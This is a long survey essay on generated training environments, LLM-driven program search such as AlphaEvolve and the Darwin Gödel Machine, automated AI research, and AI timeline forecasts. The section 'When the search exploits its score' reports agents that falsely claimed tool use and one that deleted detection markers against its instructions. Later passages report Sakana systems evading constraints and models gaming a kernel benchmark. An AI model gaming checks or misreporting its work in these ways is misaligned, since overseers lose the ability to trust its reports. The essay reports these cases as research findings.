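DeepMind aimed for variety within a restricted world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of ramps, platforms and movable objects. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for each player and a set of other players. Goals are combinations of simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". A program can generate billions of tasks from a few colours, shapes and relations.

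Most of those tasks are useless to any particular agent, so the system filters them. It runs the agent and a player that acts at random ten times each on every proposed task. It keeps the task only if the agent rarely scores high but usually beats the random player, and the random player does badly. These rules exclude tasks that are too easy, too hard or solvable by luck. The thresholds change during training, and the system copies those of the more successful agents.

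According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the last of five generations trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. In one test, removing the filter that selected training tasks lowered performance by about 65%.

Skills transferred to new tasks within XLand. The agents scored in every test task that a human could solve, including forms of hide and seek and capture the flag that they had never practised. One world, which the task generator could not have produced, had no ramp to the upper floor. An agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze it in place and walked up. But scoring required only one moment of success in two minutes, which is an easy standard to meet. On the handmade tasks, the agents met their goals for an average of 585 out of 900 time steps. DeepMind also warns that many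 of the behaviours looked accidental.

All of these tests used the same physics, objects and controls as the training. Agents that trained on XLand for another 30 minutes could learn complex new tasks that agents trained from scratch could not, but those tasks were in XLand too. DeepMind's follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, used a richer version of XLand to train an agent that adapts to a new task about as fast as a person. Adaptation depended on the size and complexity of the set of training tasks, which supports Clune's view that meta-learning needs a large supply of environments. The result doesn't show whether more colours and shapes would ever lead to skills useful outside the game.

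### Asking a language model what is interesting

Filtering tasks by difficulty still leaves many dull ones. For example, an agent that can find a red cube can always learn to find one behind a slightly different wall. OMNI (Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) used a language model to choose among tasks that the agent could learn. The model receives a list of what the agent already does well and picks tasks that people would probably find new and worthwhile. It can judge this because it was trained on so much human writing. In Crafter, a simple two-dimensional relative of Minecraft, this worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

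OMNI-EPIC (2024), by Maxence Faldor, Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune, also has the language model write the environments. The model describes a task in words, then writes a program that builds the world, gives the reward and checks for success. An agent trains on the task, and the result goes into an archive that guides later proposals. A program can in principle express any environment that a computer can simulate, so this encoding is also Darwin Complete. It is much easier to search than the outputs of a Generative Teaching Network, because the model mostly writes programs that make sense.

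In their longest demonstration, the team generated 200 tasks, and the variety kept growing. But no agents trained in that run, because the team saved computation by assuming that an agent had solved each task. The demonstration therefore shows that a language model can keep generating different tasks, at least up to 200, but not whether agents could keep learning from them. In the runs with real training, the agents learned to control simulated robots in one physics simulator, so the tasks were much narrower than the encoding allows.

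### Worlds learned from video

A model can also learn to generate varied worlds from recordings of the real one. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, a model that turns a written description into a world that a user or an agent can move around in. It generates 24 frames a second, basing each one on what has happened so far and the user's latest action. The model learned from video how water and trees look and move, so nobody has to program them.

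Genie 3 can produce far more varied scenery than POET or XLand. However, DeepMind said that a world stayed consistent for only a few minutes, agents could take only a limited range of actions, and interactions between several agents were hard to model. A search for a general learner would need to select for slow kinds of learning, which a session of a few minutes can't reward. The generated physics may also be wrong in ways that an agent learns to exploit.

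A scene needs a task and a reward before it can serve as a learning environment. DeepMind used its language model Gemini to provide both when it trained SIMA 2, a game-playing agent introduced in November 2025. SIMA 2 first learned from human demonstrations. It then practised tasks that Gemini proposed, and Gemini estimated how well it had done. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 improved through this practice in games it had not seen before and in worlds generated by Genie 3.

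This is better evidence of transfer than XLand provides, because the games come from different studios and differ in their graphics and rules. In *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the NYU games researcher Julian Togelius calls the result interesting because earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded. He is open-minded but cautious about using such agents in robots, and describes the real world as "both harder and easier than video games". SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, so much of its ability to cope with a new game probably comes from pretraining on human data, and it is hard to say how much the generated tasks added.

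### Tasks for language models

Developers who train language models have a strong reason to generate tasks automatically, because reinforcement learning uses up problems quickly. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model invent programming problems and then solve them. One kind of problem gives the model a short program and an input and asks for the output. Running the program shows whether the answer is correct, so no human has to check it.

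If the model solves a fraction p of its attempts at a problem, the reward for inventing that problem is

0 if p = 0, and 1 − p otherwise.

Impossible problems and problems the model always solves receive no reward. A problem it solves once in eight attempts receives a reward of 7/8. This formula applies nearly the same principle as POET's limits of 50 and 300.

The skills transferred beyond the generated problems. A coding model with 7 billion parameters gained about 15 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks after practising only on code. But it had already trained on a huge amount of human text and code, so the practice may mostly have made existing abilities more reliable.

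Generating tasks is much harder when no program can check the answers. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues trained one model to write mathematics questions and another to answer them, treating the most common answer as correct. The first model was rewarded most for questions that the second got right about half the time. Over three rounds, the questions got harder, and the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63%. The answering model still improved, but it can't keep improving for long if it trains on more and more wrong answers.

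In *SPICE* (2025), researchers at Meta had the question writer work from real documents that the answering model could not see. The documents supply reliable answers and a steady stream of new material, and the team found that the questions would not keep getting harder without them. Because the novelty comes from the documents, it lasts only as long as there is new human writing to draw on.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatically generated tasks to train a leading model, DeepSeek-V3.2. According to its December 2025 report, an automated system built 1,827 small environments, such as a travel database with search tools, and wrote 4,417 tasks for them, along with programs to check the answers. DeepSeek kept only tasks that the model could solve at least once in 100 attempts. Training on these artificial tasks alone improved the model's scores on outside benchmarks for using software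 tools, while training only on coding and search tasks did not.

That is the clearest sign so far that variety in generated environments can produce useful skills. But 1,827 environments is few for a general learner, and people had decided what kind to build. Developers also still wanted environments made by people. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year, which would be hard to explain if automatic generation already met their needs.

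### How complex does the world have to be?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection in 2019 that applies to all of this work. Writing in the Alignment Newsletter, he accepted that AI-GAs were a natural route to pursue but suspected that the complexity of the real world had been crucial to the evolution of intelligence. He thought it would be very hard to simulate enough of that complexity. He cited Neural MMO, a virtual world in which many agents compete for food and water, as nowhere near complex enough.

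A reader replied that people could easily build a world about as complex as the one our ancestors lived in. One person wrote the core of Minecraft in his spare time over two years, and the full game took roughly 25 developers and ten years. The reader thought that a fairly small team with $10 million to $100 million could build such a world, perhaps with custom chips to run the simulation fast enough.

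The reply is probably right about the cost of building the world, leaving aside the computation needed to run it. XLand came from a team of fewer than 20 named authors. But how many things a world rewards an agent for learning matters more than how many are possible in it. Players have built working computers inside Minecraft, yet an agent can survive there by digging a hole and eating bread. In 2023, Danijar Hafner and colleagues trained an agent called DreamerV3 to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data. The result was impressive, but they rewarded the agent for each of twelve milestones along the way, and it did not develop general intelligence.

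The results from POET and XLand partly support Shah. In both cases, the researchers expected the simplicity of the world to limit how much an agent could learn. But the results don't show that agents need something like the real world, because nobody has run an open-ended search in a rich world with anything close to the computation that evolution used. Much of the complexity that shaped human intelligence may also have come from other people, who had to be persuaded, outwitted and understood. A large population of simulated agents could provide some of that complexity without a detailed model of the physical world.

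The solution that has worked best since then is to take complexity from the real world instead of building it, which neither Shah nor the reader considered. Genie 3 takes it from video, OMNI-EPIC from a language model's knowledge of what people do, and SPICE from documents. Shah's objection is therefore less serious for a search that can use human data, but it is about as strong as it was in 2019 for a search that starts from scratch, as Clune sometimes imagined it. The searches that can avoid the objection depend on large pretrained models, so they can't progress much faster than scaling does.

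### What should researchers reward the generator for?

All the systems that choose tasks by difficulty have no way to judge whether a task is worth learning. Suppose a generator asks an agent to memorise a list of random numbers, then a longer list, then another. Each task is new, and the agent can learn each one with some effort. A generator rewarded for novelty and suitable difficulty could keep earning rewards with such lists forever, and the agent would learn nothing else of value.

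Clune thinks his most promising idea is to reward an environment if agents trained in earlier environments learn it faster than new agents do and still have something to learn there. If a new agent needs a million steps to master an environment and an experienced one needs 200,000, the environment shares some structure with the earlier ones. If the task is to memorise a list and both agents need a million steps, the environment shares no structure with the earlier ones and gets no reward. But this measurement takes a lot of compute, because a new agent has to be trained in every candidate environment for comparison. A generator could also satisfy both conditions with endless small variations on a theme, such as obstacle courses that each need a slightly different jump.

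A language model used to judge which environments are interesting would rule out many of those variations, and would easily rule out the lists of numbers. But its judgments reflect what people have already found worth writing about, so it may also reject an odd-looking environment that would have turned out to be an important step. Stanley and Lehman's argument about invention suggests that such steps are common. The microwave oven, for example, came from work on radar, which most cooks would not have found interesting.

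Researchers could instead reward the generator when its agents become better at useful work in the real world. That would keep the environments relevant, but if the search starts with incapable agents, they would all get the same score early on, and the scores couldn't be used to tell which environments were helping.

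## Do language models make the search cheap enough to compete?

A search that starts with a pretrained language model can avoid the early stage in which every candidate gets the same bad score. The model can already program and has learned from a great deal of published machine-learning research, so some of its first suggestions work and the search has something to select from. Such a search needs far fewer trials than blind search.

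### How the loop works

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-known example. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system works like this:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change and supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores any version automatically.
2. The system takes a program from its archive, plus a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
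3. A language model proposes an edit.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It can start with easy tests, so that bad versions drop out early.
5. Promising programs go into the archive with their scores, and the cycle repeats.

The archive has to keep programs both good and varied, or the prompts would soon contain near-copies of a single program. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), AlphaEvolve uses either MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length, or "islands", populations that evolve separately.

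An example from Novikov and colleagues shows why informed proposals save so many trials. A language model suggests training an image classifier with AdamW, a variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The edit adds 20 characters to the code. A program that typed random characters from a set of about 100 would have about one chance in 10^40 of producing them. Older searches avoided such odds by combining operations from a human-written list, which also limited what they could find. A language model can edit any part of the program, and most of its edits at least make sense.

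Better proposals also leave more computation for testing each one. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at DeepMind, used small language models and needed millions of proposals, so each test had to be quick. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and can use around 100 hours of computing on a single test. If each test ran for 100 hours on a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 5,000 tests would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Two million would use about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than half the computation of the largest published training run.

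FunSearch didn't benefit from larger language models, but AlphaEvolve works better as its models improve. The original AlphaEvolve used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for most proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. So much of the search's efficiency comes from computation already used to train the models.

It also needs a reliable automatic score. Novikov and colleagues exclude any problem that requires manual experiments. Even in mathematics, a good score can be hard to write. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

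### What AlphaEvolve has saved

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

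The savings in Google's own computing matter more for the comparison with scaling. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in use for over a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, by 23%, which according to Google Cloud cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These are Google's own figures, but they describe systems in daily use, and no one has published comparable figures for VeLO or DiscoRL.

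Saving 1% of the compute on a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would save 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about seven times what the 5,000 tests in the example used. But that is a small contribution to AI progress. Language-model algorithms have been improving threefold a year, and at that rate a 1% gain takes a little over three days.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the launch, lists many more uses. Google now regularly uses the system in designing its next AI chips. It also found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality somewhat. This speedup is much larger than the one Google got on Gemini, perhaps because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

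Most of the published gains inside Google make existing computations run faster without changing what a model learns or how it learns. Speed is a natural target because a computer can measure it precisely and check that the answer is still right. A new learning rule is much harder to score, for the reasons given in the discussion of small proxies.

Other groups can run this kind of search without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. The system got strong results with models that anyone can download, but those models also depend on large-scale pretraining.

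### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve improves whatever program a user gives it. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar loop to improve the agent that does the editing. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests. Clune was one of the paper's senior authors.

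The search begins with one coding agent, a language model with simple software that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent analyses logs of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

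After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were practical, such as viewing selected lines instead of whole files, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

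Zhang and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed. When the original agent made all the modifications, scores rose at first but soon levelled off. When each round could modify only the latest version, a single bad change made later progress harder. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have missed that agent. This is good evidence for Clune's argument about stepping stones, though it comes only from coding.

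The headline scores probably overstate the agents' performance. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from a subset, so it may be inflated too. The search also started from a deliberately basic agent. Anthropic had already reported 49% on the full SWE-bench Verified set using the same language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a simple hand-built agent. The two test sets differ, but the search seems to have mostly caught up with what people could already do with that model.

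The improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23.0% to 33.0%.

Throughout the search, the system changed the software around the language model but not the model's architecture, weights or training method, and people chose the test tasks. It therefore worked on none of Clune's three pillars. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts and train a new model, but left this for later work because of the computation required.

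Its successors have changed how it searches more than what it searches over. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because a high-scoring agent can fail to produce better ones. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a task, instead of in a separate search beforehand. In the original system, people fixed the procedure for making modifications. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents makes that procedure editable too and has produced gains in more than one domain. This brings the method closer to recursive self-improvement, but the agents still depend on a language model that they didn't train.

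### When the search exploits its score

A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows how the loop can reward the wrong change. Agents sometimes reported using tools, such as ones that run software tests, when they had not. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with a score meant to reduce this behaviour. The score used markers in the agents' logs to detect invented tool use, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions told it to leave them alone. The researchers found this by reading the code, which is feasible for 80 agents but much less so for a search that makes thousands of changes a day.

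The same problem occurs even when measuring something as simple as speed. The Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* revised a Stanford benchmark for writing kernels after models had found ways to score well without producing useful code. Among other changes, the lab added more varied random tests and adjusted the problem sizes so that kernel launch time would no longer distort the results. Someone has to notice each exploit before it can be fixed in this way.

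### The AI Scientist

The Tokyo company Sakana AI built The AI Scientist with academic collaborators, including Clune, to automate entire research projects. A language model proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes a paper, and another model reviews it. The first version appeared in 2024. In 2025, the team submitted three papers written by a later version to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Sakana judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard. According to Sakana AI, *Nature* published an account of the work in March 2026.

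Writing an acceptable workshop paper is impressive but a weak test of whether a system can improve AI. Reviewers, human or automated, judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, and nobody has to use its method. A search that selects for good reviews could therefore produce many plausible papers without improving any model.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that runs the ideas language models propose as real experiments. Searches that used the results often produced meaningful algorithms, but they tended to stop improving early. Using reinforcement learning to train the model that generated the ideas improved the average idea but not the best ones, because the model settled on simple ideas that worked reliably. A company hoping for a breakthrough would need the best ideas to improve.

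### Recursive's claim to beat years of human work

Clune's company, Recursive, hadn't published any technical results when it announced its $650 million in May 2026. According to The Next Web, its roadmap included publicly launching a "Level 1" autonomous training system by the middle of the year. In July, Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, said in an Amazon press release (2026) that the company's system could "outperform years of human optimization".

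The evidence for this is in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), published on June 11. The system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive tested it on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
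|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat autoresearch | Error of a small language model after five minutes of training, in bits per byte | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Seconds needed to train a small language model to a set error | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Mean score on 235 kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated hardware limit | 0.699 | 0.754 |

"Years" refers to the speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024 with a training time of 45 minutes. By June 2026 the record was 79.7 seconds, about 34 times faster. Recursive's system cut another 2.2 seconds, making training 1.03 times faster. The record it beat had taken two years to reach, but the system's own gain is roughly a month's progress at the contest's recent pace, as the record had fallen by about six seconds since March.

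The NanoChat result is stronger. Several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents had set the previous best by working together. Recursive's system beat it from the same starting point. The system then beat it again, narrowly, starting from a plain transformer trained with AdamW and improving the score from 1.059 to 0.9344. The winning programs combined changes to the architecture, the optimiser, the training objective and much else. So the search worked on two of Clune's pillars, for a model that trains in five minutes on one chip. The largest published training run used more than a billion times as much computation. Recursive also concedes that its language models may already have known many of the public techniques.

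No independent team seems to have published a check of these results. Recursive released code from its runs so others can test them, and it says it screened them for exploits and random variation. It also had to remove minor exploits from the previous best NanoChat solution before comparing that solution with its own. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, validates new records, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026). Wang (2026) linked a slightly better Recursive time, 77.34 seconds, to the contest's public repository, but the link doesn't establish that Jordan accepted it.

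METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified all 77 speedrun records set up to March 2026. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and METR rated none of those four as a deep idea or a breakthrough. But it points out that recent human records are similar, and that four cases are too few to show a difference. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold speedup in that period. Deeper ideas multiplied that by only 1.5, for a total of 31-fold, so agents that are only good at routine improvements could still contribute a lot.

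But the largest share of the speedup, a factor of 6.7, came from techniques that others had already invented and that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries. Prime Intellect, a company that runs its own AI research, had AI agents work on the contest for about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. In a later experiment, Prime Intellect tested 18 leading models in 153 runs of up to eight days. It chose the speedrun to measure research ability, and was not very confident that the methods found there would work in real training.

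Small contests sometimes produce methods that matter for large models. People invented the Muon optimiser for the speedrun, and developers adopted it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR examined four speedrun records credited to AI agents, and none had produced such a method.

### Sakana AI and modest computation

Sakana AI has also set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement. Unlike Recursive, it thinks self-improvement can work on the computing budget of a country like Japan, without the huge clusters of the largest American and Chinese developers. Its main evidence is ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve that solved optimisation problems with only 150 proposals. ShinkaEvolve also found a new way to balance the load between the parts of a mixture-of-experts model, a language model that uses only some of its weights at a time.

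The figure of 150 leaves out the training of the language models that made the proposals. If Sakana relies on models from larger developers, it benefits from their scaling without paying for it. Another of Sakana's examples, ALE-Agent, also fits the argument poorly. It beat 804 people in a programming contest, and Sakana credits that result partly to "massive inference-time scaling", meaning a lot of computation while the agent was working on the problem.

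The laboratory acknowledges that some of its own systems drifted away from the conditions they were designed for, some found ways around their constraints, and some made changes that passed a benchmark but failed in use. It calls these failures the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

### An addition to scaling, for now

So language models do make the search practical, but only because most of the computation was already done when the models were trained. GPT-4's training took nearly 30 times as much computation as the 5,000 tests in the earlier example. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is limited by the language model it uses. When a developer trains a better model, a search that uses it also improves, even if the search method stays the same.

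At present, search is better described as something developers add to scaling than as a competing approach. If, hypothetically, a search needs a model that scaling will produce in 2029 and then takes three more years to reach general AI, it can't finish before 2032. Meanwhile, developers who are scaling can use the same search to speed up their own training, as Google has done.

People who favour the search-based route reasonably reply that the starting point needn't determine where the process ends. Programmers had to write early compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, by hand in machine-level code, and then used them to build better compilers that replaced them. Similarly, a search could begin with a transformer trained on human text and eventually find an architecture and a learning rule that make transformers obsolete. Socher summarises the case as "AI is code, and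 AI can code." Sakana's plan includes a stage in which agents write and test the code of their own underlying models.

The results so far don't rule this out, but testing a replacement for the base model is much harder than testing a kernel. A kernel takes seconds to time, whereas a new architecture's advantage may appear only after a large training run. Better proposals reduce the number of trials, but not the compute needed for each full-size trial.

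Clune seems to expect some delay. In July 2026 he told Schlak that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. Such a system might still need time to reach general AI.

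## How do scaling-based forecasts reach their dates, and is search already in them?

Clune's estimate of a 50% chance within five years is a personal judgement. Forecasts built on scaling usually start from measurements, such as growth in computation, test scores, or the speed of AI research itself. All of these already include some of the contribution of automated search, so a forecaster who adds the effect of search must avoid counting it twice.

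### Comparing required and affordable computation

Cotra forecast the year in which a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. For each year, she estimated how much computation the training would take and how much a developer could buy. Her probability for that year is the chance that the developer could buy enough.

Her six biological anchors are guesses at the requirement with 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI gives these medians and weights:

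- **Lifetime anchor:** 10^28 FLOP, 5%. It starts from what a brain computes between birth and the age of 32, with an upward adjustment because machines tend to be less efficient than brains.
- **Three neural network anchors:** 10^32, 3 × 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP, 65% between them. They assume a network that runs on about as much computation as a brain.
- **Genome anchor:** 10^33 FLOP, 10%. It assumes a similar network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.
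- **Evolution anchor:** 10^41 FLOP, 10%.

The last 10% is for the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra's neural network anchors differ in their horizon, H, which is the time it takes to find out whether a change to the model has helped. H ranges from one second to a billion seconds, or 32 years. She assumes a model that needs about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and learns from about 10^13 examples. If each example lasts H seconds, training takes roughly 10^29 × H FLOP, but her own distributions centre on about ten times that. For a horizon of 30,000 seconds, about a working day, the higher figure is 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

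Combined with her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms, the anchors give an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Cotra's forecast already includes search. Epoch AI describes the evolution anchor as a very large search over architectures and environments. The genome anchor also has an outer loop like evolution's, but assumes that gradients make it far more efficient. Cotra thus put 20% of her weight on these two anchors, which both resemble an AI-GA. The evolution anchor hardly affects the median, because it contributes almost nothing before 2050. Dropping it and spreading its weight over the other anchors would raise the chance by 2050 from 47% to about 52%.

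### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review, traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data show about 200%. Effective computation, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

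The difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold growth a year moves the date by about a decade. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 11 orders of magnitude below the middle neural network anchor. Effective computation would grow by that much in 20 years at the slower rate and in less than 11 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later than 2040 partly because she expected growth to slow once spending approached its ceiling.

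Cotra assumed slower progress than her computer vision study found, because nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model and optimise for it directly. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains.

She moved her median to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's own contribution to research, which moved the date from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox then put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

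According to the review, Cotra's original date was about twenty years too late. That judgment is premature, because general AI hasn't arrived and the judgment depends on newer forecasts being right. Her error about algorithmic progress is better established, because researchers have measured that progress.

The review also revisits Yudkowsky's argument for a date before 2050. He reasoned that either deep learning would succeed quickly or, if it was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a new paradigm first. So far, deep learning has been faster. On this argument, an AI-GA matters most if scaling is slow.

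### Extrapolating time horizons

METR's time horizons measure AI progress without estimating how much computation general AI needs. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

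A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of a professional's work, because most jobs depend on context and on results that no program can score. METR's human testers have about as much background for each task as a new hire would.

By the spring of 2026, the best models were too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, so METR (2026) called any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. On November 20 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a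 person about a working week. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, slightly faster than the earlier rate of every four months.

A forecaster can turn this trend into a date by choosing a target. Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year is a 50-fold increase, or 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 20 months, which gives a date of mid-2028. If the doubling time lengthened to six months, the date would be late 2029.

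The choice of target horizon is the weak point of these forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) lowered the horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans matter less. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by 30%, though it could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. At the same doubling time, a 30% reduction delays the date by only about two months.

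A larger concern is that the trend may not apply to work that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside companies point the same way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks:

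| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough curve fitted to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. A working week is nearly twenty times longer than the October horizon, but the horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend.

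Ramez Naam is more sceptical about both the growth and the level. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he points out that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. The same rough curve supports him, giving about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, although 80% is well outside the range of the data. Agents seem to have some success on harder research tasks well before they become reliable at them.

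### The Capabilities Index

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Companies test their models on different benchmarks, so Epoch fits a statistical model that uses the overlap to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. The units are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161, rising by 15 points a year. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September.

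The index can't supply a date by itself, because there is no agreed score that counts as general AI. Forecasters use it to connect other quantities. For example, the AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, models a feedback loop. Better AI does more of the coding and research, which makes algorithms improve faster, which leads to better AI. The group forecasts three milestones:

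- An **Automated Coder** is good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the closest of the three to general AI.

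Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain a simplified version for the first milestone. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that u − 1, the part of the speed that AI has added, doubles at a steady rate. The time until an Automated Coder is then

doubling time × log₂[(u at the milestone − 1) ÷ (u today − 1)].

In August, Kokotajlo estimated a current speedup of 2, a speedup of 20 at the milestone and a doubling time of five months. These estimates put the milestone 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, away, in May 2028. If the current speedup were only 1.5, the date would be five months later.

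The speedup is hard to measure. In surveys, Anthropic employees reported a speedup of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier METR study found a speedup between 1.04x and 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

The full model adds the growth of computation and the effect of automated research on later progress. It also uses time horizons and revenue as alternative ways to date the Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave nearly the same date. Their agreement was weak evidence, because the forecasters had guessed many of the inputs and the forecast changed a lot within three months.

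### The November revision

The change followed an 11-week investigation by METR researchers inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they found the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computation was not the cause.

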